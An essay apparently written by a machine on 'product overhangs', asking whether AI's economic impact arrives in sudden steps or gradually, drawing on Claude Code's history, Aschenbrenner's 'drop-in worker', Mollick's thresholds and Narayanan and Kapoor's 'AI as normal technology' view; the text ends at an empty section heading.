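# Product overhangs and the shape of AI's impact: sudden steps or a smooth curve

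## What a product overhang is and what counts as a step

A product overhang is the gap between what an existing AI model can do and what available products let people do with it. The model is the trained system that turns a request into text, code or commands. The product is everything the customer uses, from the chat window to the settings that let the model open a file. Companies improve models and products at different rates, so a model can have an ability for months before anyone outside a laboratory has a practical way to use it.

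Some observers expect people to start using this stored ability all at once when the right product arrives, causing a jump in AI's effect on work and output. Others see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the computer, and expect firms to take years to absorb it however good the product is. Because they disagree about the shape of a curve, data can settle at least part of the dispute, if both sides mean the same thing by a jump.

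### Claude Code and the origin of the term

Boris Cherny popularized the term "product overhang" for the situation in which a model can already do more than existing products let it do. Cherny is an engineer who joined the AI company Anthropic in September 2024 and created Claude Code there, a coding agent that writes, runs and edits software over many steps instead of only suggesting the next line. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from May 2026, he recalled that the coding products of late 2024 were all editors or add-ons to editors. They offered little more than autocomplete, in which the programmer typed part of a line and the model finished it. Cherny and his colleagues felt that the model could already do more and that nobody had built the product to let it.

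He had some reason to feel this way. Soon after he arrived, a colleague rejected a code change he had written by hand and told him to use an in-house research tool instead. He told The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), a newsletter and podcast for software developers, that the tool took about 40 seconds to start and that he needed half a day to work out its settings, but that it then produced a complete, working change on the first attempt. Later he let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model at the time, run commands on his computer and asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script, in a language he did not know, that got the answer from his music player. The model already had these abilities, but ordinary engineers had no convenient way to use them.

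Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Code in November 2024. About 20% of the engineering team used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth, according to *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025). In a February 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (transcript on Versolexis), Cherny recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked at the usage chart and asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use the tool, which he wasn't.

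That same interview shows that the term is older than Envisioning's glossary entry *Product Overhang* (2026) suggests. The entry, added on 31 July, ties the phrase to a Y Combinator appearance around the launch of the model Claude Opus 5. This is probably the on-stage conversation that Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026) places in late July. Cherny had spoken of an "insane feeling of product overhang" five months earlier, and he used the term again with Platformer in May. Both times he was describing late 2024, but the interviews don't make clear whether he already had the term then.

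Less ability lay unused in 2024 than the story first suggests. In a December 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted, Cherny wrote that a year earlier Claude had struggled to produce correctly formed commands and had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. His colleagues first used Claude Code for routine commands and for unit tests, the small programs that check other code, and he told Y Combinator that the model was still pretty bad at the tests. Anthropic's policy was to build for the model it expected in six months. The overhang was real but fairly narrow. It covered routine commands and, with patience, an occasional whole code change, while most of what later made Claude Code famous needed models that did not yet exist.

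### From the model to changed work

An ability in a model affects the statistics only after several stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. First, a company trains the model. That company or another then deploys the ability, which means making it available to users, whether or not they use it. The release is the date of deployment. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology, and the adoption lag is the time between the release and a given user's productive use of it. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, including the accompanying changes to work, organisations and rules.

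A product overhang covers only the start of this chain, between the model and its deployment. Once a product on the market lets people do the task, any remaining delay is adoption lag or slow diffusion. Writers often conflate these delays with the overhang. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that Pat Grady, a partner at the venture capital firm, advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what large companies have deployed. That gap includes any product overhang, but also every tool that a company could already buy but hasn't. Envisioning's glossary also stretches the term by counting tasks that a model could do but that nobody has thought to give it. If an existing product would do the task on request, the obstacle is the user's habit, which a new product may not change.

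Cherny does not claim that closing the first gap closes the rest. He told Platformer that AI is like the tractor, which he said took about 70 years to outnumber horses in the United States because farmers needed training, early machines cost too much, and a tractor that worked for wheat did not work for corn. He expects AI to face the same difficulties but get through them far more quickly, and he said that companies have to change all their business processes, which takes time. Someone can therefore believe in product overhangs and still doubt that national output will jump.

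### Steps, kinks and smooth growth

A step is a change in the level of a series that is large compared with the series' usual movement and is complete within a short, stated time. A kink is a lasting change in slope without a jump in level. Smooth growth has neither. Three invented series show the difference. Each gives the number of new applications that developers publish per week, scaled so that the first week is 100.

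| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 150 | 149 | 151 | 150 |
| Kink | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 117 | 128 | 139 | 150 |
| Smooth growth | 100 | 106 | 112 | 119 | 126 | 134 | 142 | 150 |

The step series usually moves by a point or two a week, then rises by 50 in a single week and stays at the new level. The kink series gains 2 points a week up to week 4 and 11 points a week after that. The smooth series grows by about 6% every week. All three start at 100 and end at 150, so anyone who looked only at weeks 1 and 8 would see the same 50% rise and could not tell which kind of change had produced it.

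The words "against its usual movement" matter for AI products because many of them grow exponentially. If a product's users double every month, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, it gains as many users in the last month as it had gained in its whole history. The line on an ordinary chart looks nearly vertical by then, though the growth rate has never changed. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the same line is straight. A doubling is therefore a step only if it follows months of much slower growth. Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, the page for a February 2026 podcast interview with Cherny, reports that daily users had doubled in the previous month. But Cherny said in the podcast, according to Versolexis's transcript, that Claude Code's growth had been getting steeper all along, so the doubling looks more like part of an acceleration than a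 break.

A brief spike in use does not count as a step. If a million people try an application one week and nearly all of them leave the next, use ends up close to where it started.

### The variable, the time unit and the level

Whether Claude Code caused a step inside Anthropic depends on what one counts. Use of the tool rose in a step and then grew slowly. The share of engineers using it went from 20% to 50% in four days. Orosz reported that by September 2025 more than 80% of those who write code used it day to day, so the next 30 points or so took about ten months. The two measures differ a little, but not enough to explain the slowdown.

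Claude Code's share of Cherny's own code grew more slowly. He told Rachitsky, the podcast's host, that it was writing perhaps 20% of his code when Anthropic released it to the public in February 2025, perhaps 30% in May, and all of it from November. In the Y Combinator interview, published two days before, he put the February figure at about 10%. These are rough recollections by the man who runs the product, but in both accounts heavy use of Claude Code began many months before he relied on it for most of his code.

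The numbers shrink again further along. Orosz reported that pull requests per engineer rose by 67% while Anthropic doubled its engineering staff. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and a count of them is a poor measure of the changes' value and doesn't show whether the rest of the organisation kept up. According to Fortune (2026), once Claude Code had sped up the writing of code at Anthropic, reviewing it became the constraint, followed by maintainability and security. So the amount of code written can jump while the amount of finished software rises slowly. As for jobs, Cherny told Platformer that his team was hiring engineers as quickly as it could.

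The time unit can create a step or hide one. The first week of Claude Code at Anthropic is a steep climb on a daily chart but a single jump on a quarterly one. With a long enough interval, any rise looks like a jump, even the tractor's 70-year rise on a chart with one point per century. This is why the definition requires a stated time. A three-year rise is sudden to an economic historian but slow to a firm deciding whom to hire next spring, even if they agree on all the facts.

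Whether a change counts as a step also depends on whether it is measured in one firm, a whole sector, or a nation. The product that half of Anthropic's engineers took up within a week was "not initially a hit" with the public, Cherny told Rachitsky, and many months passed before outsiders understood what it was for. A year after its public release, it accounted for 4% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. Steps at individual firms can disappear in a total. Suppose each of a hundred equal firms doubles its output in the week it adopts a new tool, and one firm adopts it each week. Their combined output rises in a straight line, by 1% of its starting level each week for a hundred weeks.

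### Three causes of a sudden change

A step in a series may not come from a product overhang, even when the variable, the time and the level are all stated. A new product built on an old model can cause a step, but so can a new model that crosses a threshold of usefulness inside an unchanged product. A price cut or a burst of publicity can also bring in users when neither the model nor the product has changed.

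The release of Claude Code to Anthropic's staff in November 2024 fits the first description because the model already existed and the product was new. Cowork, a version of the same agent for office work that Anthropic put into its desktop application in early 2026, seems to fit it too. People had been struggling with the command line to use Claude Code for tasks other than programming, such as monitoring tomato plants and recovering wedding photographs from a damaged disk. A small team built an ordinary window for the agent in about ten days. Cherny told Rachitsky that Cowork, unlike Claude Code, was an immediate hit.

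His own switch to AI-written code "was instant", he told The Pragmatic Engineer, when he began to use the model Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before its release in November 2025. He had already been using Claude Code for a year, so this step in his work came from a much better model in the same product and released no stored ability. Envisioning's glossary misses this distinction in its main example of an overhang, the rewriting of Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one programming language into another. Opus 5 did the job in 11 days with a single prompt and some steering, while according to the entry it would have taken months of human engineering with earlier models. If the earlier models could not do it, the new ability came from the new model.

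Publicity is the hardest of the three to rule out. Diana Hu of Y Combinator suggested to Cherny that everyone had discovered Claude Code while away for the holidays at the end of 2025, and he agreed that many people found Opus 4.5 then. He added that use inside Anthropic had been growing exponentially for months. A jump in public use in January 2026 could therefore reflect two weeks of free time and heavy discussion on social media, some weeks after the model had changed, or it could reflect ordinary adoption lag. Cowork appeared when the excitement had hardly faded, so even that fairly clean case is less clean than it looks.

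In principle, we can separate the causes by changing only the product or only the model. If people do better with the new product on the old model, the model already had the ability and the product made it usable. If they do better with the new model in the old product, the improvement did not come from an overhang. But companies seldom space out their launches. Orosz reported that use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in the three months after Anthropic made it generally available in May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the same month, and Cherny has said that growth turned upwards with that model.

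## The case that new products release impact in jumps

The argument for jumps lies scattered over essays, interviews and company reports. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ability accumulates unused. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote at the end of 2025 that "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it", a line that Chopra (2025) quoted in *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*.
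2. Software reaches all its users at once. A company can change a web application overnight for everyone with an account, whereas every farmer who wanted a tractor had to buy one.
3. A single obstacle can block many uses, and a product can remove it. "When one breaks, everything behind it comes flooding through," Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote of such bottlenecks in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter from December 2025.
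4. People and firms already have the accounts, devices and budgets. In January 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, counted more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT and one million business customers, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.
5. So when the right product arrives, impact jumps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the rise in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

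Not everyone quoted here endorses the whole argument. Nadella expects a "messy process of discovery", and Aschenbrenner claims only that his conclusion is plausible. The list also omits a necessary condition for a jump in impact, which is that no other obstacle of similar size remains after the product removes the first.

### Evidence that ability goes unused

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from tests that keep the underlying model the same and change what surrounds it. Aschenbrenner calls such changes "unhobbling". They include further training, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software that makes a model plan a task, attempt it and check the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on tasks that required it to act on its own. Situational Awareness reports that the bare model scored 5%, the version OpenAI first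 released scored 20%, and a version with more training, tools and better scaffolding scored nearly 40%. On a coding test, the older GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it.

Extra training changes the model, so only part of METR's 35-point gain came from ability the original model already had and a better product could have put to use. The GPT-3.5 result is clearer evidence of an overhang because only the software around the model changed. But both results are test scores and don't measure paid work.

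In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reported that leading models could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert more than 30 minutes, up from about one minute in 2022. By September, Mollick (2026) judged in *The Overhang* that the newest models could do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", and were already enough to transform large sections of the economy.

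The companies that sell the models also emphasise this gap. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the distance between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that its "frontier users" use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user, Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, called closing the gap the biggest story in AI in 2026. He blamed workers who give AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or far too big, according to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Nadella describes a similar "model overhang" and expects people to unlock abilities later through better prompts, further training or the right use, according to The Decoder's summary of his post in *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues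 AI's real problem isn't capability*.

This evidence covers more than a product overhang. Friar's heavy users and average users can mostly buy the same products, so the sevenfold difference between them comes from habit, skill or need. Chatterji's explanation is also about habits.

The speakers also sell AI, and if customers believe that the shortfall lies in how they use it, the remedy is to use more. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that countries without enough AI could fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". He was writing for the governments his programme courts. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that talk of a gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI has not clearly found a product that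 most people want. He points out that four in five users open ChatGPT no more than about twice a week, and concludes that it has not changed their lives.

The claim could be true despite the commercial interest behind it, but unused ability doesn't establish it, because two explanations fit equally well. The right product may be missing, or the work may be hard to hand over because people struggle to find suitable tasks, describe them and check the results. Both explanations predict a large gap today between what AI can do and what people use it for, so only the release of a good product can distinguish them. Ordinary users should then soon catch up with enthusiasts if the product was what they lacked, whereas enthusiasts should pull further ahead if the work is hard to hand over.

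OpenAI described the gap as widening in January 2026, three years after it launched ChatGPT. That somewhat favours the second explanation, but not decisively, because models improved so fast in those years that the gap could have grown even if each new product released a good deal of ability. A chat window may also be a poor tool for most jobs. In March 2026 Mollick was still arguing that people often lack the right tools when the AI is good enough. In its own report, OpenAI does not predict a surge. It says greater capability brings no productivity gain until people use AI fully in real work.

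### What existing accounts can and cannot do

If the second and fourth premises hold, AI avoids delays that slowed earlier machines. Aschenbrenner uses Microsoft Office as an example, which had about 350 million paid subscribers when he wrote. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year without finding new customers. He thought the price reasonable because the add-on would only have to save an average worker a few hours a month.

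Software reaches people quickly, but they can take longer to notice it. In June 2024 Anthropic added "artifacts", small programs that the model writes and runs beside the conversation, to its Claude chatbot. Everyone with an account got the feature on the same day, but many presumably didn't know they had it. Mollick was delighted with artifacts, but he had to tell his readers to open a menu, choose "feature preview" and switch the feature on.

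A software budget works in a similar way. It lets a firm buy quickly once the firm is convinced, but the firm must first see the few hours saved. So the two premises make a step in sign-ups or first trials quite likely. A step in output also requires the product to fit the work.

### Thresholds and bottlenecks

Mollick's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, published on One Useful Thing in mid-2024, uses digital cameras to explain why a small improvement might have a large effect. Their resolution rose steadily for years while few people bought them. Once their pictures were about as good as a Polaroid's, they took over the market within a couple of years. People switch to a new tool when it becomes better than the old one, so steady progress in the tool can produce an abrupt change in its use.

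He had just seen this happen in his own work. Earlier in 2024 he had asked GPT-4 to copy camera sales figures out of an old document, and it produced nonsense. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it almost perfectly, and he decided to use AI for such tasks from then on. This was a jump for one user and one task, and it came from better models, not from an ability that earlier models already had.

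Claude's artifacts are a closer example of a product overhang. GPT-4 had been able to write and run code for over a year through Code Interpreter, which Mollick considered the more complete tool. But he found artifacts faster, easier and more interactive, enough to cross "a threshold of use". Some of the difference may have come from the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also new and he liked its manner. He admits that thresholds in AI are hard to measure and often a matter of "experience and vibes".

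People reach their thresholds at different times, too. An accountant who needs every figure right will wait longer than a student who wants a rough chart. A million such users add up to a smooth curve, as do the hundred firms that adopt a tool one by one. The total jumps only if one improvement meets the thresholds of a great many users at once.

A shared bottleneck could cause such a jump, as Mollick argued in December 2025. He borrowed the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the early electrical industry often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Engineers concentrate on such a problem because so much depends on it, and the whole system advances when they solve it. Mollick's example is presentation slides. For more than a year AI models had been able to read sources, pick out the main points and plan a talk, but they had to build each slide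 by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image model, Nano Banana Pro, that could draw legible text and tidy layouts. NotebookLM, a Google research tool, began to produce each slide as a finished picture in any style he asked for, which made the older skills in reading and summarising much more useful.

Even here the release of impact was incomplete. Users couldn't edit the pictures, and Mollick did not expect consultants or designers to lose their jobs, since they also have to win people's agreement and work out what a client needs. He gives a clearer example from medicine, where researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. The work took two days, compared with roughly twelve work-years by the usual method. However, the model could not open supplementary files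 or email authors for unpublished data, so a human expert had to handle those cases. They accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they ruled out full automation.

For that one task, taking two days instead of twelve years is clearly a step. Whether medicine gains as suddenly depends on the stages that follow, and in drug research Mollick expects that it will not. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, patients still have to join trials and regulators still have to read the applications. The bottleneck, he writes, "migrates from intelligence to institutions". His essays therefore support jumps in particular kinds of work much better than a jump in total output. In an interview for Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, he described the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a sudden leap in ability, but said that most of the time AI just keeps getting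 better across the board.

### Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker

The product Aschenbrenner has in mind would avoid the second obstacle, because it would deal with most obstacles itself. He calls it a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, talks to colleagues on the internal chat, uses ordinary software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He thought it needed three abilities that GPT-4 lacked: absorbing a company's background knowledge, working on one problem for far longer than a few minutes, and operating a computer as a person does. He thought it would probably need somewhat better models too, "but possibly not even that much better".

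The jump happens if laboratories build the drop-in worker before firms have adapted to the models that precede it. Those earlier models are useful, but firms must redesign their work around them, which is slow and tedious, and laboratories keep improving the models in the meantime. When the drop-in worker arrives, most of the gains from the earlier models would still be unrealized. Firms can use it without redesigning anything, so they would realize all the gains at once. Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom".

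In a hypothetical example, a firm's output starts at 100. Each year a better model would allow it to produce 25 more, until year 4, when the drop-in worker arrives and makes 200 possible.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output the best model makes possible | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One year to integrate each model, none for the drop-in worker | 100 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
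| Three years to integrate each model, none for the drop-in worker | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Three years to integrate every model, drop-in worker included | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 175 | 200 |

The firm that integrates quickly gains 25 in each of years 2 and 3, then 50 in year 4. The slow firm gains nothing for three years and then doubles its output. So slow integration, which sceptics usually cite as a reason not to expect a jump, makes the jump bigger, but only if the drop-in worker avoids the integration delay. In the last row it doesn't, and output rises by 25 a year with no jump.

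All this is a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected something like the drop-in worker by 2027, with wide error bars, and that date is still a year off. Mollick reported in September 2026 that models can do weeks of work, which comes close to the description, except that they need a person to guide them. Aschenbrenner's forecasts of ability have held up well so far. When he wrote, a leading model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and he expected models to master it within another generation or two. By May 2026 leading models scored between 88% and 94%, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

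His revenue forecast has held up less well. He suggested that a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review from March for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, called this his clearest miss because the best figure at that point was $60 billion, though there were still some months to go. But he had based the forecast on steady exponential growth, with revenue continuing to double every six months, so a shortfall is evidence against that trend and doesn't test whether a jump will come. He also wrote in a footnote that revenue might lag while firms struggled with the intermediate models and then rise abruptly. Disappointing revenue in 2026 is therefore about as consistent with his theory as with the view that there will be no jump. He also has money at stake, because he founded an investment firm focused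 on artificial general intelligence, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

### Access, trust and turbulence

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that a worker of this kind would simply drop in to a workplace. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she described a colleague who manages her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward university websites and written guidance that is partly out of date. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception, who can approve it, and which people prefer a call to an email, and she has to stay on good terms with all of them. None of this is intellectually difficult, but most of it isn't written down anywhere a model could read it. Toner suspects that a system built to handle it at Georgetown would be of little use elsewhere.

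Trust is a further problem. An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there. Toner thinks that such attacks already hold back the use of agents. A firm also needs someone to answer for a wrong payment or a leaked file. It can dismiss or sue an employee, but when an agent makes the mistake, a manager has to accept the blame for work that he or she did not do and may not have checked. Nadella's plans also involve integration work, since he wants developers to build systems that manage an AI's memory, access rights and use of tools.

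Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that new employees also arrive without passwords, contacts or anyone's trust, and that companies have a routine for this that takes weeks. Fitting an agent into that routine would take far less time than redesigning the whole firm. But the routine suits a few people at a time, each of whom is legally responsible for what they do, and a firm that wanted a thousand agents at once would need a different process. For a typical firm, the most likely result is a delay of more than zero but less than three years, between the last two rows of the table. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation could slow medicine and law in particular, but his larger argument doesn't depend on them, because he thinks that automating AI research alone would set off much faster progress.

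Besides disagreeing with him about the delay, Toner objects to following a smooth trend to its end point and treating whatever happens on the way as unimportant. She trained as a chemical engineer, and she compares the development of AI to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The whole box ends up at one temperature, and its average temperature may barely change, but for a long time it contains very hot and very cold swirls. She expects AI to be similarly uneven. It improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, where the necessary background is already in text and where nobody is trying to trick it. Some uses will spread enormously, while others that look no harder to a person will hardly spread.

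Toner tentatively suggests that the drop-in AI worker may come too late to cause a large jump in impact. By the time it exists, firms that were good at adopting earlier AI systems, many of them new, may already have changed their industries and captured much of the gain. She says that uneven progress could still be very disruptive.

The accounts Mollick heard from executives in late 2026 resemble her picture. In almost every company that had adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, according to *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026). These are executives' unaudited impressions. The teams were finishing projects that had occupied dozens of people for months, and were intruding on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments. The companies had infighting and urgent questions about how to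 coordinate the work and train everyone else, but no general boom in productivity. Mollick attributes much of this to the products, which pair one person with one AI or a group of agents, so a company that gives powerful AI to 10,000 employees ends up with 10,000 private accounts.

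## The case that adoption and institutions keep impact gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people and organisations change more slowly than software does, which would explain why companies can hand out powerful AI and see no general boom in productivity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and don't mean that AI is trivial or about to stop improving.

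Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further a month later in *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches or beats people at most valuable work, would not bring sudden economic effects. In September, they answered readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

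### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from a new AI technique to the wider economy into four stages. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as their essay, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main obstacles to speeding it up.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
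| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | Last-mile problems; capability versus reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations; laws and norms |

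Methods are the techniques that give models their abilities. Researchers can slow progress in methods by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But the forecast doesn't depend on this limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says its argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

A company then has to turn the ability into a product, and the final stages of that work can take a long time. The models that choose what people see on social media have become steadily more general, but engineers still write the rules and interfaces around them by hand, on the order of a million lines of code. The product also has to be reliable. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but legal work is different from answering exam questions, and a judge won't excuse an invented precedent even if the other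 nine cited are real. Errors also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 50-step task correctly only about 36% of the time.

Where mistakes are dangerous, companies have to gather experience slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand the trials only a little at a time.

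The point about hand-written code is out of date. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and a small team at Anthropic built Cowork in about ten days. The product stage has probably become much shorter, at least for software companies. Somebody is therefore more likely to release an overhang quickly, but the change does less to speed up the two stages that follow.

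Early adopters have to learn what a product is good for, change their habits and find out where it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, that averages 12 to 84 minutes across all workers. The survey predates coding agents, so the hours must be higher by now, but it shows that a product can have many users and still take up a small share of work time.

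Safety concerns slow adoption further where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Developers find it harder to foresee what could go wrong in use when a model is more complex. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool built by the company Epic, which did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

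In the adaptation stage, firms reorganise, professions change their norms and governments change laws. These changes often require many parties to agree, so their timing is hard to predict. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

### Factory electrification

The main historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Inertia was part of the reason, but factory owners who switched to electric power also found that it did not make their factories much more efficient.

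A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned its machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. An owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the same building and the same way of working. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factory layouts around the production line. They also had to control production differently, give workers more autonomy, and change whom they hired and how they trained them. Firms in many industries had to work out how to do this by experiment.

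Factories could buy electric motors for much of this time. Most of the delay was adoption lag and slow diffusion, which a better motor would not have removed.

One case can't establish how long AI will take. Rebuilding a factory is expensive and stops production, whereas a firm that sells software or advice can reorganise without rebuilding anything. The example is better evidence for the order of events, in which firms first use a new technology to do the old work in the old way, than for the figure of 40 years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests search, social media and the smartphone as closer comparisons, since each took off within years. But these cases mostly show how fast people adopt consumer products. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the internet barely affected GDP despite its popularity.

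### Why releasing an overhang clears only one queue

A product overhang is a delay at the second of the four stages. Releasing the missing product ends that delay, but users still have to go through the later stages. If an industry needs one year to get a good product, two years for its staff to learn to use it and five years to reorganise around it, a company that releases the product immediately cuts the total from eight years to seven.

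A more capable model shortens the remaining seven years only if it makes the learning and reorganising easier, as Aschenbrenner expects the drop-in worker to do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* that they were "extremely skeptical" of agents that would bypass careful evaluation and integration, so they expect slow impact even if capabilities improve quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 and interest in their essay rose, they told new supporters that neither the release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will determine the pace of impact.

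They also doubt that many industries will get useful products at the same time. A model's abilities may be general, but developers have to make them useful in one field after another. AI code editors such as Cursor succeeded partly because they let programmers check the AI's text at several levels of detail. A hospital or a law firm has different problems and needs its own solution. Much of the knowledge developers would need is also private or unwritten. So useful products may arrive "at vastly different times in different sectors or jobs".

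Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with sudden steps in particular jobs. If translators' work changes abruptly one year and bookkeepers' work three years later, AI's total impact can still rise smoothly. They rule out only a jump in which a large part of the economy becomes automated at once.

Another reason to expect slow change is that once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses value and workers turn to whatever the machine can't yet do. In a note from around September 2026, Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity. He expected people to be left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but still essential, and pointed to software companies that still need engineers although AI writes nearly all their code.

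This argument is weaker than the one about queues because it assumes that AI will not also learn the work between the tasks. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. That is probably true of the dispute about jobs, but the queues would still affect the speed of change even if AI did cover that range.

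### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor coined this slogan for people who treat everyone with access to an AI product as if they had adopted it. Their best-known figure is that almost a year after OpenAI released the first reasoning model in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. As enthusiastic users themselves, they found this "frankly pretty depressing".

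The figure shows that access and use are different, but not why. Daily use is a strict measure, since someone who used a reasoning model once a week would count on only one day in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor give no separate figures for free and paying users. They do report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the model automatically. So at least part of the delay came from a fault in the product, as believers in overhangs would expect.

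They also criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than earlier services. They object that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until people's friends joined, that Spotify was at first invitation-only, and that Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged for it. ChatGPT was useful on the first day and widely talked about, so the chart shows curious people trying something new. A year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users, so average growth had fallen from about 50 million a month to about 8 million. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, also had a spectacular start and then became "something of a dud".

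Unlike Threads, ChatGPT recovered from the slowdown after its first rush of users, and it had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026. But the objection to the chart still holds, because two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

Other writers still saw a wide gap between access and use in late 2026. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thought that the revolution could take a century. He had just spent a few weeks away from work for his wedding and noticed how easy it would have been not to think about AI at all. He argues that AI has given most people few tangible new goods, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions. In November, the historian Lee Vinsel wrote in his newsletter, *How to Think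 About Technology* (2026), that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Both remarks are personal observations, not measurements.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

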